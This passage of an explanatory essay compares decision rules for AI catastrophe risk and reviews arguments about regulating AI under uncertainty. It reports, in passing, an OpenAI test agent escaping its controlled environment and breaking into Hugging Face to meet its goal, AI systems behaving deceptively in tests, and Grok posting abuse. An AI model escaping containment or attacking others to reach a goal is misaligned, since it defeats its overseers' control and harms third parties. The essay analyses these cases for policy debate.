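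Ngo advises people to talk about models where possible, and to say "I see vanishingly few plausible paths by which we survive" instead of "we're all going to die". People who do give a number should say whether they have adjusted it. Ngo expects this to help because he thinks unknown gaps in people's models seldom change what they should do, and the best plan is usually the one their models support. He makes an exception for people who think the gaps are very large, who would put more effort into preparing for the unexpected. They disagree with others about policy as well as wording, and clearer wording would reveal that disagreement but not settle it. His advice also applies to surveys. If a questionnaire asks only for a percentage, two researchers may both answer 5%, one because her model shows little danger and the other because he hardly trusts his frightening model.

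## Finding which decision rules the category allows

A decision rule is a method of choosing between options. The table lists the main rules for possible catastrophes and what an official needs to know to apply each one.

| Rule | What the official has to know | Least informed category in which it works |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | The value of every outcome and its probability | Quantifiable risk |
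| Cost-benefit analysis with a catastrophe premium | The same, and how much extra weight a catastrophe deserves | Quantifiable risk |
| Cut-off for negligible risks | Whether the probability is below the cut-off | Quantifiable risk, or bounded uncertainty if the whole range is on one side of the cut-off |
| Break-even analysis | The value of every outcome and bounds on the probability | Bounded uncertainty |
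| Maximin over a range | The value of every outcome and bounds on the probability | Bounded uncertainty |
| Hurwicz rule | The value of each option's best and worst outcomes, and how much weight to give the worst | Knightian uncertainty |
| Minimax regret | The value of every outcome | Knightian uncertainty |
| Maximin | Which option has the least bad worst outcome | Knightian uncertainty |
| Anti-Catastrophe Principle | That an outcome would be catastrophic, and that nobody can assign it a probability | Knightian uncertainty |

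Most of these requirements are minimums, so an official who knows the probabilities can still use maximin, though she would be ignoring evidence. The Anti-Catastrophe Principle is an exception because it stops applying once someone can justify a probability.

The rules can disagree about the same choice. Suppose a government has to decide whether to let companies proceed with a powerful new kind of AI system or to restrict it. The values below are invented and put all good and bad results on one scale:

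| | The AI is safe | The AI is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | −1,000 |
| Restrict | 40 | −20 |

### Rules that need a probability

The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If p is the probability that the AI is unsafe, the two options are worth:

Proceed: 100 × (1 − p) − 1,000 × p = 100 − 1,100p

Restrict: 40 × (1 − p) − 20 × p = 40 − 60p

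At a probability of 1%, proceeding is worth 89 and restricting 39.4, so the government should proceed. At 10%, proceeding is worth −10 and restricting 34, so it should restrict.

Householders pay more for fire insurance than the average loss it covers, because a fire could ruin them. A government can likewise give a catastrophe extra weight by multiplying the catastrophic loss by a premium, k, so that proceeding is worth 100 × (1 − p) − 1,000 × k × p. At a probability of 4%, proceeding has an ordinary expected value of 56 and restricting 37.6, so the government should proceed. If it counts the catastrophe double (k = 2), proceeding is worth only 16 and it should restrict. The premium reflects how much the government minds a catastrophe and cannot replace a missing probability.

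Some regulators ignore any danger whose probability is below a set level, such as one in 100,000. In the example this cut-off doesn't change the decision, because proceeding has the higher expected value at such low probabilities anyway. It matters when the stakes are far larger. If the catastrophe had a value of −10 million and a probability of eight in a million, proceeding would have an expected value of about 20 and restricting about 40. An official using the cut-off would still proceed, because she would treat the probability as zero. To apply the cut-off, she needs only a reliable upper bound below it, not an exact probability. Nobody has justified an upper bound that low for extinction through AI.

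### Rules that work with a range

Break-even analysis starts from the outcomes and asks how probable the catastrophe would have to be to change the decision. Restricting gives up a gain of 60 if the AI is safe (G) and avoids a loss of 980 if it is unsafe (L). The two options have the same expected value when

p = G ÷ (G + L) = 60 ÷ (60 + 980) ≈ 5.8%

The official can work this out without knowing anything about the probability. She then only needs to know whether the probability is above or below 5.8%, which is often easier to establish than its exact value.

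| Probability that the AI is unsafe | Proceed | Restrict |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89 | 39.4 |
| 5% | 45 | 37 |
| 5.8% (break-even) | 36.5 | 36.5 |
| 20% | −120 | 28 |

If the evidence limits the probability to between 1% and 5%, the official should proceed, because proceeding has the higher expected value throughout that range. If the range is 1% to 20%, expected value does not determine the choice.

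The same method works when the range is in dollars. If a cybersecurity rule costs $200 million and would prevent between $300 million and $8 billion in losses, a government can adopt it without knowing which figure in that range is right.

When the range includes the break-even probability, a cautious official can apply maximin to the expected values. She finds each option's lowest expected value in the range and chooses the option whose lowest value is higher. The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors called this maximin expected utility. For the range from 1% to 20%, the lowest values are −120 for proceeding and 28 for restricting, so she restricts. For the range from 1% to 5%, the lowest values are 45 for proceeding and 37 for restricting, so she proceeds.

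In this example both options get worse as the probability rises, so the cautious rule depends only on the upper end of the range. A range of 0 to 6% leads to the same decision as a range of 5% to 6%. A company that wants permission to proceed therefore has to show that the danger cannot be high, and evidence that the AI may be very safe doesn't help. An analyst who raises the upper end from 5% to 6% by intuition reverses the decision.

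The law professor Daniel Farber wanted a rule that also considers what might go well. *Uncertainty* (Farber, 2012) proposed an "α-precautionary principle" for regulators who can't quantify a danger. The regulator gives the worst expected result a weight of α (alpha), between 0 and 1, and the best expected result the remaining weight. Suppose one model of a policy predicts $1 billion of harm and another $10 billion, and nobody knows which is right. With α at one half, the regulator would count the harm as $5.5 billion. In the AI example, with a range of 1% to 20% and the same α, proceeding scores −15.5 and restricting 33.7. The official would prefer to proceed only if α were less than about a quarter.

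### Rules that use only outcomes

Under Knightian uncertainty there is no range to work with. Three well-known decision rules for this situation date from around 1950. *Games Against Nature* (1951), a RAND Corporation research memorandum by the mathematician John Milnor, compares such rules by their axioms.

Maximin picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature* (Gustafsson, 2022) traces the rule to the statistician Abraham Wald. The worst outcome of proceeding is −1,000 and the worst outcome of restricting is −20, so maximin picks restricting. The rule doesn't use probabilities, so it would pick restricting whether the probability of an unsafe AI were 50% or one in a million. Maximin also requires less knowledge of the outcomes than its rivals do. An official can use it if she knows whether a catastrophe or a lost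 industry is worse, even if she can't say how many times worse.

Leonid Hurwicz, an economist who later shared a Nobel prize, set out a less pessimistic rule in 1951 in notes for the Cowles Commission, according to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020). Each option gets a score:

α × worst outcome + (1 − α) × best outcome

Here α is the weight on the worst outcome, as in Farber's principle, which extends the same idea to expected values. Some teachers put α on the best outcome instead, so readers may need to check which convention a source uses. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010), for example, describes α as a "coefficient of optimism".

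Proceeding scores 100 − 1,100α and restricting scores 40 − 60α. These are the expected-value formulas with α in place of p, so the options again tie at about 5.8%. With only two outcomes, α has the same effect as a probability, even though it is supposed to express caution rather than belief. An official who refuses to estimate the danger and sets α at 50% will choose as if she thought catastrophe and safety were equally likely.

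Unlike maximin, the Hurwicz rule responds to benefits. Farber applied his principle to climate change, with a worst case of $1,000 trillion in losses and a best case of a $1 trillion gain. Even with a weight α of only 0.01 on the worst case, he arrived at a loss of about $9 trillion, enough to justify heavy spending on prevention. He thought nanotechnology was different because it might bring enormous benefits, so he recommended safety research and limits on public exposure but no halt to development. In the AI example, if safe AI were worth 1,500 instead of 100, the official using the Hurwicz rule would restrict only if she gave the worst case more than about 60% of the weight, whereas under maximin she would still restrict.

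Minimax regret comes from Leonard Savage, who proposed it three years before his book made the case for single probabilities. An option's regret is the difference between its result and the best result available in the same circumstances. The official finds the largest regret for each option and chooses the option for which it is smallest:

| | Regret if the AI is safe | Regret if the AI is unsafe | Largest regret |
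|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 0 | 980 | 980 |
| Restrict | 60 | 0 | 60 |

Minimax regret favours restriction here, but it does not always favour caution. In an investment exercise in the University of Hong Kong's *Strategic reasoning*, it selects the largest of four investments, even though that one does worst in a poor market, because a smaller investment would miss too much in a strong market. The slides from TU Delft recommend the rule to elected politicians, who may have to justify their decisions afterwards.

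However, the rule has an odd weakness in that adding an option nobody would choose can change its recommendation. Suppose someone proposes removing all existing safety rules, a reckless option worth 2,000 if the AI is safe and −3,000 if it is not. Restricting would then have a regret of 1,960 if the AI is safe, while the largest regret would be 1,900 for proceeding and 2,980 for the reckless option. The rule would switch from restricting to proceeding, so a lobbyist could change the recommendation simply by proposing a bad option.

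Rules without probabilities may look like a way to avoid the trouble with equal chances, where the answer depends on how someone divides up the future. Gustafsson argues that no plausible rule avoids it. His proof uses three options and a future in which one state has been split into two:

| | State 1 | State 2a | State 2b |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1 |

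Nobody has reason to think any state more probable than another. Before the split, A gave 2 in state 1 and 1 in state 2, and B gave the reverse, so they were equally good. If splitting a state makes no difference, they are still equally good. B and C are equally good too, because swapping B's results in states 1 and 2b gives C. So A should be as good as C, but C is better than A in state 2a and never worse.

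To avoid this contradiction, a rule has to give up something. Maximin, the Hurwicz rule and minimax regret all ignore the split, so they rate A and C as equal. An official can fix this fault by first discarding any option that is never better than another and sometimes worse. But she can't claim that leaving out probabilities makes her choice independent of how she described the future.

### The Anti-Catastrophe Principle

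The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has criticised the precautionary principle but accepts a narrower version for catastrophes, which he called the Anti-Catastrophe Principle in *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle — and Managing Fear* (2005). It applies to "catastrophic risks to which probabilities cannot be assigned", and for these he thought regulators might well do best to follow maximin. The principle therefore doesn't cover a minor harm of unknown probability, or a catastrophe for which someone has justified a probability.

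In the AI example, the principle leads the government to restrict as long as the probability is unknown. If researchers established that it was 3%, the principle would no longer apply, and expected value would favour proceeding. If they established that it was 10%, the government would keep restricting, but on the basis of expected value.

The condition is less clear for bounded uncertainty. If people know only that the probability lies between 1% and 5%, they cannot assign a single figure, yet it would be strange to use maximin when proceeding has the higher expected value at every point in the range. A sensible reading would reserve maximin for ranges that include the break-even probability. Other supporters of maximin, including the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, add conditions, such as that people care little about the gains they give up.

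Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that the legal precautionary principle already obliges states to reduce the danger of human extinction from AI. On their account, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone preventive measures if delay could have irreversible consequences. This principle covers far more cases than Sunstein's condition, because scientists can lack full certainty about a harm and still put well-founded bounds on its probability.

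### When outcomes are missing

Peterson's *An Introduction to Decision Theory* classifies maximin and minimax regret as rules for "decisions under ignorance", where the outcomes are known but their probabilities are not. When the outcomes are also unknown, both rules fail, because maximin needs the worst outcome of each option and minimax regret needs the best outcome in every state. Even the rule of discarding an option that is never better than another assumes that the official has listed all the circumstances in which it might be better.

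Even with a coarse list of outcomes, maximin can't be used to choose between the options. The list can include a worst outcome, since "everyone dies" is a complete description and few people would say that anything is much worse. But someone who doesn't know what the options might lead to can't rule out extinction under either, so both have the same worst outcome. Restricting AI, for instance, might leave humanity without the means to stop a pandemic.

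The methods that still work under ignorance do not require a complete list. Kay's robustness is one, because spare capacity and a manual switch can help in disasters that nobody has described. Nordström recommends two more for governments that use AI. One is to examine how officials frame a decision, meaning how they define the problem and which options they consider. A ministry that asks which AI system to buy for deciding benefit claims has left out the option of buying none. The other is to use what she calls temporal strategies, which concern the timing of decisions. A government might approve the system in one town for a year, decide in advance what would make it end the trial, and consider the rest of the country later.

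These methods also have drawbacks. Nordström warns that delay can harm society, and that the technology may change so fast that a regulation is out of date when it takes effect. She also doubts that time or new information will remove the uncertainty, so regulators can't rely on waiting for a complete list. Deciding in stages helps only if the first stage can't cause the catastrophe. A year's trial in one town limits the damage from an unfair benefits system, but it may not contain a system that can copy itself to other computers.

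These methods favour options that a government can reverse, but they don't rank options the way expected value or maximin does. In the AI example, favouring reversible options usually means restricting first, because a government can lift a restriction later but can't undo a catastrophe. Even a restriction may not be fully reversible, since it might drive the researchers to another country for good.

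### The plausibility threshold

A rule that uses only outcomes depends heavily on which outcomes are on the list. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, report a central objection to maximin, that it focuses on the state with the lowest payoffs however low they are. Anyone who can add a terrible outcome to the list can therefore control the decision. Suppose a company claims that restricting AI at home would let a hostile state build it first and enslave the world, and values this outcome at −2,000. Maximin now favours proceeding, because the worst outcome of proceeding is only −1,000. The company's opponents can reverse the decision by describing an outcome of proceeding that they value at −3,000.

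Supporters of these rules therefore need a plausibility threshold, the minimum credibility a scenario must have to count. Farber builds one into his principle by asking regulators for the best and worst cases that are "plausible enough to be worth considering". Gardiner likewise counts only realistic threats.

Without a probability threshold, a government can end up acting on any threat it can imagine. *Worst-Case Scenarios*, an essay in the London Review of Books, recounts that in 2003 American authorities suspected al-Qaida of hiding the coordinates of its targets in the pixels of pictures, and that soldiers at times filled Grand Central Station in New York. The essay connects this with the "One Per Cent Doctrine", under which officials acted on possible threats without spending time on their probabilities. The doctrine's name refers to a 1% threshold, but a threshold has no effect if nobody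 checks whether a threat reaches it.

Setting the threshold by instinct is also unsafe. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010), in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, argue that fear makes people neglect probability and exaggerate the benefits of protective measures. A vivid story about killer robots may pass the threshold while a duller but better-supported one about software failing in a port does not.

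If the threshold is a number, such as 1%, someone has to show that the probability is at least that high. The case is then one of bounded uncertainty, with a range from 1% to 100%. In the AI example, maximin makes a difference only if the threshold is below 5.8%. Any danger that passed a 6% threshold, for instance, would justify restricting on expected value alone. But if the threshold is below 5.8%, the official has to explain why such a low probability is high enough to count.

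A threshold can also be stated in words. An official might take a scenario seriously only if every step is consistent with established science, something similar to each step has happened or succeeded in a test, and independent experts have failed to find a fatal gap. Such a threshold still involves a judgement of likelihood, because dismissing a scenario as far-fetched means treating it as too improbable to matter. But the judgement is only yes-or-no, and people make such judgements all the time without being able to say whether a danger is closer to 2% or 20%.

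So nobody can defend maximin by claiming that the likelihood of a catastrophe is completely unknown. An official who knew nothing about that likelihood could not dismiss the company's story about the hostile state either. She has to apply the same threshold to the dangers of proceeding and of restricting, and publish what she left out and why.

### Choosing a label for its result

Because each category allows different rules, people have a motive to choose the category that allows the rule they want. For example, two officials who both privately guess that the chance of an unsafe AI is 3% may agree about AI but make opposite decisions. One treats the guess as a justified probability and proceeds. The other says that nobody can justify a probability, applies the Anti-Catastrophe Principle and restricts AI.

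The incentive to use a label such as "unquantifiable" depends on how the particular agency or court treats it. Farber reports that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to discuss possible terrorist attacks on nuclear facilities in its environmental impact statements, on the ground that nobody could quantify the risk. Under Sunstein's principle, the same label would be a reason for strong protection.

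Druzin and colleagues show how a label can support a legal argument. They write that there is no scientific consensus on the exact probability of extinction through AI but that people generally agree it is above zero, and they then apply the precautionary principle. They also cite a survey in which, they say, more than a third of AI researchers put the odds of extinction at 10% or higher. In the invented example, a government that accepted 10% would restrict on expected value, without needing the precautionary principle. If it did not accept the figure, the survey would show only that many researchers are worried. The survey result is compatible with a lack of consensus, but a reader should notice when an argument uses a number to show that a danger is serious and then uses the lack of one to choose the rule.

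Someone can have a motive for choosing a label and still be right, so a critic has to test the label itself. One test is whether the person using it applies the same standard of evidence to AI's benefits as to its risks. A company that says nobody can estimate the chance of a catastrophe, but forecasts that AI will add exactly $4 trillion to the economy, should explain why the second forecast is so much easier. A campaigner who trusts a 20% forecast of extinction but dismisses forecasts of medical progress as guesswork should also explain the difference.

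The critic can also ask what evidence would move the danger into another category, and whether the person who classified it would then accept that category's decision rule. Someone who calls AI a Knightian uncertainty should be able to describe a record or a tested model that would make it a quantifiable risk. If no imaginable evidence would change the label, it probably expresses a policy preference. An even better check is to have one group classify the danger, with written reasons, before another group works out what each rule recommends.

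Analysts often do not need to settle the category, because they can repeat the calculation under the neighbouring one and see whether the decision changes. In the AI example, a cautious official restricts whether the range is 1% to 20% or has no bounds. But it matters a great deal whether the upper end is 5% or 20%, so her reviewers should examine that figure most closely.

The weights need similar scrutiny, because under the Hurwicz rule an official can switch from proceeding to restricting by raising α from 5% to 6%, and no experiment could show that either figure was wrong. Farber suggests that an oversight body such as the Office of Management and Budget, which reviews federal regulations for the White House, should publish standard values of α and examine important departures from them. An agency that used 5% for AI and 50% for pesticides would then have to explain the difference.

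## Testing arguments that uncertainty is a reason not to act

Most people who cite uncertainty as a reason not to regulate AI don't want governments to do nothing. Tokson describes them as saying that policymakers should ignore catastrophic risks from AI because nobody can quantify those risks. But Narayanan and Kapoor, his main opponents, write in AI as Normal Technology that governments should act, though not by restricting AI development. Cowen supports and has funded research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people want. A government that doesn't require licenses for AI models can still fund safety research, require companies to report accidents and help hospitals protect their computers. These measures may be justified even if the evidence is too weak to justify a ban.

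### Cowen's case for going ahead

In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen (2023) argues that people can imperfectly foresee the short-term effects of a radical technology, but not the later ones. Nobody who saw the first printing presses, he argues, could have predicted the scientific revolution, the religious wars of the seventeenth century or the writings of Lenin and Hitler. He recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI, which treats every specific scenario as fairly unlikely. Human extinction is then one distant possibility among many, and he doesn't think people should be impressed that someone can describe it.

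Cowen also explains why intelligent people come to expect a disaster. Destroying things is easier than creating them, so a story in which AI kills everyone is short and clear, while it is much harder to describe how millions of people might adapt to AI in ways nobody planned. Someone who keeps trying to imagine the future from scratch will therefore become more pessimistic, whether or not they learn anything about AI.

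He expects readers to ask whether they would board a plane if they had no idea whether it could land. He answers that nobody can stay on the ground. Americans have lived for decades with US dominance abroad and without radical technological change at home, and he thinks this period is ending whatever they decide about AI. He argues that if upheaval is coming anyway, they should at least get something in return. AI could bring immense benefits, help people deal with other threats to their survival and keep the United States ahead of China. He therefore concludes that "we should take the plunge."

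In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander reduces Cowen's argument to the claim that because nobody has any idea what will happen, everything will be fine. He calls this the "safe uncertainty fallacy" and says people used to make the same mistake about timing, treating their ignorance of when powerful AI would arrive as a sign that it was far off. He could not work out the strongest version of Cowen's argument, so he tried three possible versions.

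One version starts from the low base rate of things killing off humanity and concludes that, without strong evidence, people should keep their estimate of the risk very low. Alexander replies that others can pick a different base rate. Of perhaps a hundred major inventions since the start of farming, none has killed everyone, which suggests a rate near zero. But on about a dozen occasions a more intelligent human species followed an earlier one and, by his account, wiped it out each time, which suggests a rate near 100%. His second count is loose, but he uses it only to show that Cowen would have to defend his choice of reference class, which his essay doesn't do.

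Another version of the argument is that extinction is only one of many possible scenarios. Alexander's alien starship example, discussed earlier, shows why the number of scenarios doesn't tell us how likely extinction is. Cowen might answer that he claimed only that each scenario was unlikely, not that all were equally likely. But AI could kill everyone in many different ways, and their chances add up, so extinction could be fairly likely even if each way is unlikely.

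In the last version, a danger's probability counts as zero until someone proves the danger is real. Alexander compares this with early statements about the coronavirus. Doctors found no studies on whether it spread between people and announced that there was no evidence that it did, though there was also no evidence that it didn't. He also complains that Cowen's phrase "distant possibility" could mean 1% or 33%, which lets Cowen tell people not to worry without dismissing the danger.

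These are good replies to someone who is estimating a probability, but Cowen may instead be defending a general policy of letting people try inventions and correcting the mistakes. He appeals to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that no planner can gather the knowledge spread among millions of people, and says that Americans designed or tolerated a decentralised society so that they could take such plunges. A society that stopped an invention whenever someone could describe a disaster would have stopped fire and the printing press. The policy can be good even if nobody can predict how any single invention will turn out, so following it under uncertainty is not a fallacy.

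Cowen's policy has worked because people survived their mistakes. If each of a hundred inventions makes a society 10% richer, together they make it almost 14,000 times richer. If one of them instead halves the society's wealth, it still ends up more than 6,000 times richer, so it was right to allow them all. But if one kills everyone, the gains from the other 99 are lost too. People can't learn from the historical record how likely that is, because no one would be alive to record it. The policy is therefore well supported for a homework chatbot, whose mistakes a school can undo, but poorly supported for a system whose failure nobody could undo.

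He also applies his agnosticism unevenly. He writes that nobody can foresee even the medium-term effects of radical technologies, but expects the good effects of AI to outweigh the bad considerably and sees no prospect of international cooperation. If rough forecasts like these are acceptable, pessimists may make them too. And the end of stability doesn't determine how fast companies should develop AI, because they can still wait for safety checks.

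However, Cowen is right that restricting AI does not return us to a safe world, and that a story's clarity is not evidence that it is likely. *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023) describes an interview in which he made a separate, political argument that people who fear AI are too willing to reduce freedom and strengthen the state because of a risk that is far from certain.

### Restrictions that people can reasonably reject

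Narayanan and Kapoor develop this political argument more carefully. In their view, a liberal democratic state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". A government that restricts AI because of a forecast must be able to explain the forecast to the public, and it depends on the forecaster for that explanation. They argue that forecasters of extinction cannot justify their numbers, so the government has no explanation to give. Restrictions are even harder to justify when they burden some people more than others. A ban on open models, which anyone can download and run, would take something valuable from the companies and researchers who use them in order to prevent a harm that many of them consider imaginary.

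Narayanan and Kapoor infer that anyone who wants restrictions has the burden of proof. They therefore look for reasons why forecasters might overestimate the danger, but not for reasons why forecasters might underestimate it. They promise to scrutinize low estimates in the same way if people ever use those to justify restrictions. Their longer essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, also discusses opposition to California's AI safety bill. Some opponents were companies protecting their interests, but according to the essay, many of the scholars who opposed the bill objected mainly that the government was exceeding its authority on grounds they found unconvincing.

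Tokson replies that this principle would invalidate a large share of existing law and prevent most new regulation. Governments have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetically modified organisms when experts could only estimate or guess at the danger. He concedes that AI is more uncertain than any of these, and that regulation might still be unjustified if it sacrificed benefits greater than the harm it prevented. He claims only that uncertainty alone does not rule out regulation.

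Tokson's examples show that a government can give people reasons for a restriction without giving them a probability, though the fact that governments often act this way doesn't show that they are entitled to. In January 2020 nobody could have justified a probability that the new virus would kill millions. But an airport could have told passengers that it was checking their temperatures because the virus made people seriously ill, travellers might carry it, and the check took a minute. Even a passenger who doubted that a pandemic was coming could have seen that the check was reasonable. Closing the airport for a year would have required much stronger reasons. The principle therefore supports requiring better reasons for more severe restrictions, so that a ban needs more justification than a duty to report accidents. It doesn't support forbidding every restriction for which no probability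 can be justified.

When Narayanan and Kapoor assign the burden of proof, they also consider only the freedom of the people the state would restrict. Someone who stores dynamite in an apartment building can't reasonably demand that the neighbours first prove how likely it is to explode, because the neighbours have a claim not to be endangered. People disagree about whether an advanced AI system resembles dynamite, but that is a disagreement about facts, and assigning the burden of proof to one side can't settle it. Someone who looks only for errors in one direction also can't tell whether an estimate is too high or too low overall.

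The two writers moved closer to a sliding scale in a later essay, written for the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026. They call a government measure more "extraordinary" the more precautionary it is (aimed at harm that has not yet happened), the more it restricts people not directly responsible for the harm, and the more it bypasses normal democratic procedure. They say precaution is sometimes warranted but needs a stronger justification.

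A developer's responsibility depends on how the harm happens. If a criminal uses a chatbot to write malicious software, the developer has only supplied a tool. Reuters' *OpenAI models 'go rogue'* (2026) reports a case in which the developer's own system did the damage. OpenAI said in July 2026 that an agent it was testing had escaped from a controlled environment, reached the internet and broken into the AI company Hugging Face to meet its testing goal. A rule about how developers run such tests would restrict the people responsible for them, so by Narayanan and Kapoor's scale it would be less extraordinary than a ban on open models.

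They also claimed in 2024 that restricting AI development was likely to increase the risk of extinction. In a comment on the essay in AI as Normal Technology, a reader objected that the uncertainty applies to this claim too. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can know that a restriction would raise it. The reader also asked why they wanted policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but did not say that the policies should also help if it is high.

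The 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute describes how restrictions on AI could do harm. If only a few companies were allowed to build powerful models, thousands of products would depend on the same ones, and a single flaw would affect them all, as happened when worms attacked Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Few researchers outside those companies would have enough access to study safety. And a society that relied on keeping models secret would be badly prepared if someone stole one.

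The attack on Hugging Face is a real example of a restriction getting in a defender's way. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports complaints that the company could not use models from OpenAI or Anthropic to defend itself and had to use Chinese ones, because the American government had required those companies to limit their models' cybersecurity abilities before release. But the attacker was also an American frontier system, which its developer was still testing, so the same incident shows why people want stricter controls. The restriction also limited what released models could do, not the development of new ones. One case can show that a restriction may backfire but not how often, which Narayanan and Kapoor would need to know to say that restrictions are likely to increase the risk overall.

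### Waiting until more is known

A more modest argument is that governments should learn more before they restrict AI. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid 2024 YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further measurements ruled out an impact. A government that had started building a deflection mission as soon as they announced the risk would have spent a great deal of money that it could have saved by waiting. If researchers may soon find out whether AI is dangerous, a law passed today could be equally wasteful.

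The argument for waiting for more evidence is sound if the evidence will arrive before the harm does and the government will still be able to act on it. The argument also doesn't settle whether companies should be allowed to proceed while the government waits or be made to wait as well.

The invented example from the discussion of decision rules shows what the choice depends on. Proceeding was worth 100 if the AI was safe and −1,000 if it was unsafe, and restricting was worth 40 or −20. Suppose the AI has a 5% chance of being unsafe, and research will reveal the truth in two years. A government that restricts first can lift the restriction if the AI turns out to be safe. It then gets 100 if the AI is safe and −20 if it is not, minus the cost of the delay, say 5 points:

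0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × (−20) − 5 = 89

A government that proceeds and watches avoids the cost of the delay. But if the AI is unsafe, there is some chance, q, that the catastrophe will come before the evidence does. The expected value is then 94 − 49q:

| Chance that the catastrophe comes first, if the AI is unsafe | Proceed and watch | Restrict first |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94 | 89 |
| 10% | 89.1 | 89 |
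| 50% | 69.5 | 89 |
| 100% | 45 | 89 |

Without any research, proceeding would be worth 45 and restricting 37, so both governments can gain a lot from learning whether the AI is safe. Proceeding while they learn is the better choice only if q is below about 10%. More generally, it is better if the delay would lose more than 980 × p × q, where p is the probability that the AI is unsafe. Nobody can justify values of p and q for human extinction, so governments can't use the formula to make the real choice. But it shows that people who recommend waiting to restrict AI have to argue that the warning will probably come in time.

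In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a system that misunderstood its instructions badly enough to cause a catastrophe would have failed much earlier. Their example is a robot whose owner tells it to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, people would immediately shut it down and redesign it. They think organisations adopt all technology this way, giving a system important work only after it has proved reliable at less important work. They accept that some systems have already behaved deceptively in tests, but consider this an engineering problem that developers can work on before and after release.

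The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts very rapid progress, disagrees. Its paper *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the boldest users, not the most careful, determine how fast a technology spreads. Hospitals have been slow to adopt AI for predicting sepsis, and one well-known tool missed two-thirds of cases. But in a study the project cites, 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without any decision by their hospitals to adopt it. In 2025 the chatbot Grok, after an update the project describes as untested, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. The company briefly took it offline, and millions of people went on asking it questions once it was restored. The project also expects that within two to ten years AI systems will be improving themselves so quickly that evidence about earlier systems will soon be out of date.

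The Grok affair supports both sides. The failure was public and came long before any catastrophe, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But it barely slowed the chatbot's use, so an early warning may not be enough. The value of 89 or more for proceeding and watching rests on the assumption that the government would act on the evidence when it came.

Acting can also take years, which is a reason to start early on slow work, such as training inspectors, even if the decision on restrictions can wait. The AI Futures Project gives examples of people wishing that an earlier generation had prepared, by building nuclear power stations or prescribing antibiotics more sparingly. It concedes that distant dangers are harder to foresee and prevent, and asks only for basic steps against the most serious ones. Tokson rejects a wait-and-see policy altogether because action may then come too late, but this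 argument is weaker against a government that uses the time to prepare.

### Setting speculative dangers aside

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if people don't know whether it is zero but could find out through research. They use the asteroid YR4 as an example. They say its real chance of hitting the Earth was always either 0% or 100%, and the astronomers' 2% reflected only the limits of their measurements. A 10% estimate of the chance of nuclear war within ten years, by contrast, mainly reflects the fact that the future is still open, and further observation is unlikely to settle the matter. Narayanan and Kapoor count a catastrophe caused by a misaligned AI as a speculative risk, but not nuclear war.

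The AI Futures Project finds this distinction incoherent, arguing that nobody has an objective probability of nuclear war either. On Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters gave less than a 16% chance of nuclear war before 2050, and another quarter gave more than 40%. Separately, two groups of skilled forecasters gave estimates of the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war that differed by a factor of ten. Someone who knew the whole future would put nuclear war and an AI catastrophe each at 0% or 100%. For both, a fact nobody knows yet might settle the question, such as whether China's leader plans to invade Taiwan. The project accepts that AI is the harder case, but only by degree.

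Some questions are easier to settle by measurement than others, so "incoherent" is too strong. Telescopes can measure the few quantities that an asteroid's path depends on, whereas a war depends on decisions that leaders have not yet made. AI raises both kinds of question. Researchers may discover whether a certain training method produces deceptive systems, but they can't discover today which methods companies will use in 2040.

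Calling a risk "speculative" doesn't establish how large or how well understood it is. The 2% for YR4 came from a tested physical model, so it was a quantifiable risk by the standards set out earlier, even though Narayanan and Kapoor call it speculative. A speculative risk can also be high. Suppose the evidence shows that a plant is equally likely to have or lack an engineering flaw, and that a plant with the flaw has a 40% chance of exploding. Nobody knows whether the risk is zero, and an inspection could settle it, but until then the chance of an explosion is 20%. The plant's managers should send for an inspector and keep people out of the building in the meantime. Similarly, if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that research could settle the question about AI, that is a good reason to fund the research, but it doesn't justify ignoring the danger until the results arrive.

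The AI Futures Project adds that ignoring such dangers has gone badly before. On 3 March 2020, Cowen described two schools of thought about the coronavirus. "Growthers" extended the rising curve of infections and expected a pandemic. "Base-raters" thought the world rarely changes quickly and the worst outcomes were unlikely, even if they couldn't say exactly why. Cowen did not choose between them, but wrote that his concerns were rising. The growthers turned out to be right. The project thinks people should have acted on their best model at the time instead of waiting for certainty that might come too late.

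One success does not show that growthers are usually right, and the project itself mentions the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910. It replies that it only wants people to use their best judgement under uncertainty and not act as if they were sure of safety. That is reasonable advice, but in March 2020 people knew that recorded infections were doubling every few days, and they had the record of earlier pandemics. Most forecasts of an AI catastrophe rest on weaker evidence. The project also admits to guessing part of its opponents' position, because Narayanan and Kapoor never explicitly recommend ignoring speculative risks.

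### Tiny chances of enormous losses

Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God even if they think his existence very improbable, because any chance of gaining eternal happiness or escaping eternal hell outweighs every finite pleasure. Narayanan and Kapoor warn in AI as Normal Technology that calculations about AI can lead to the same kind of conclusion. Some people count extinction as the loss of everyone who might ever have lived. If that comes to a quadrillion people, a one in a billion chance of extinction has an expected loss of a million lives. With larger estimates of the future population, preventing extinction always takes priority over every ordinary problem.

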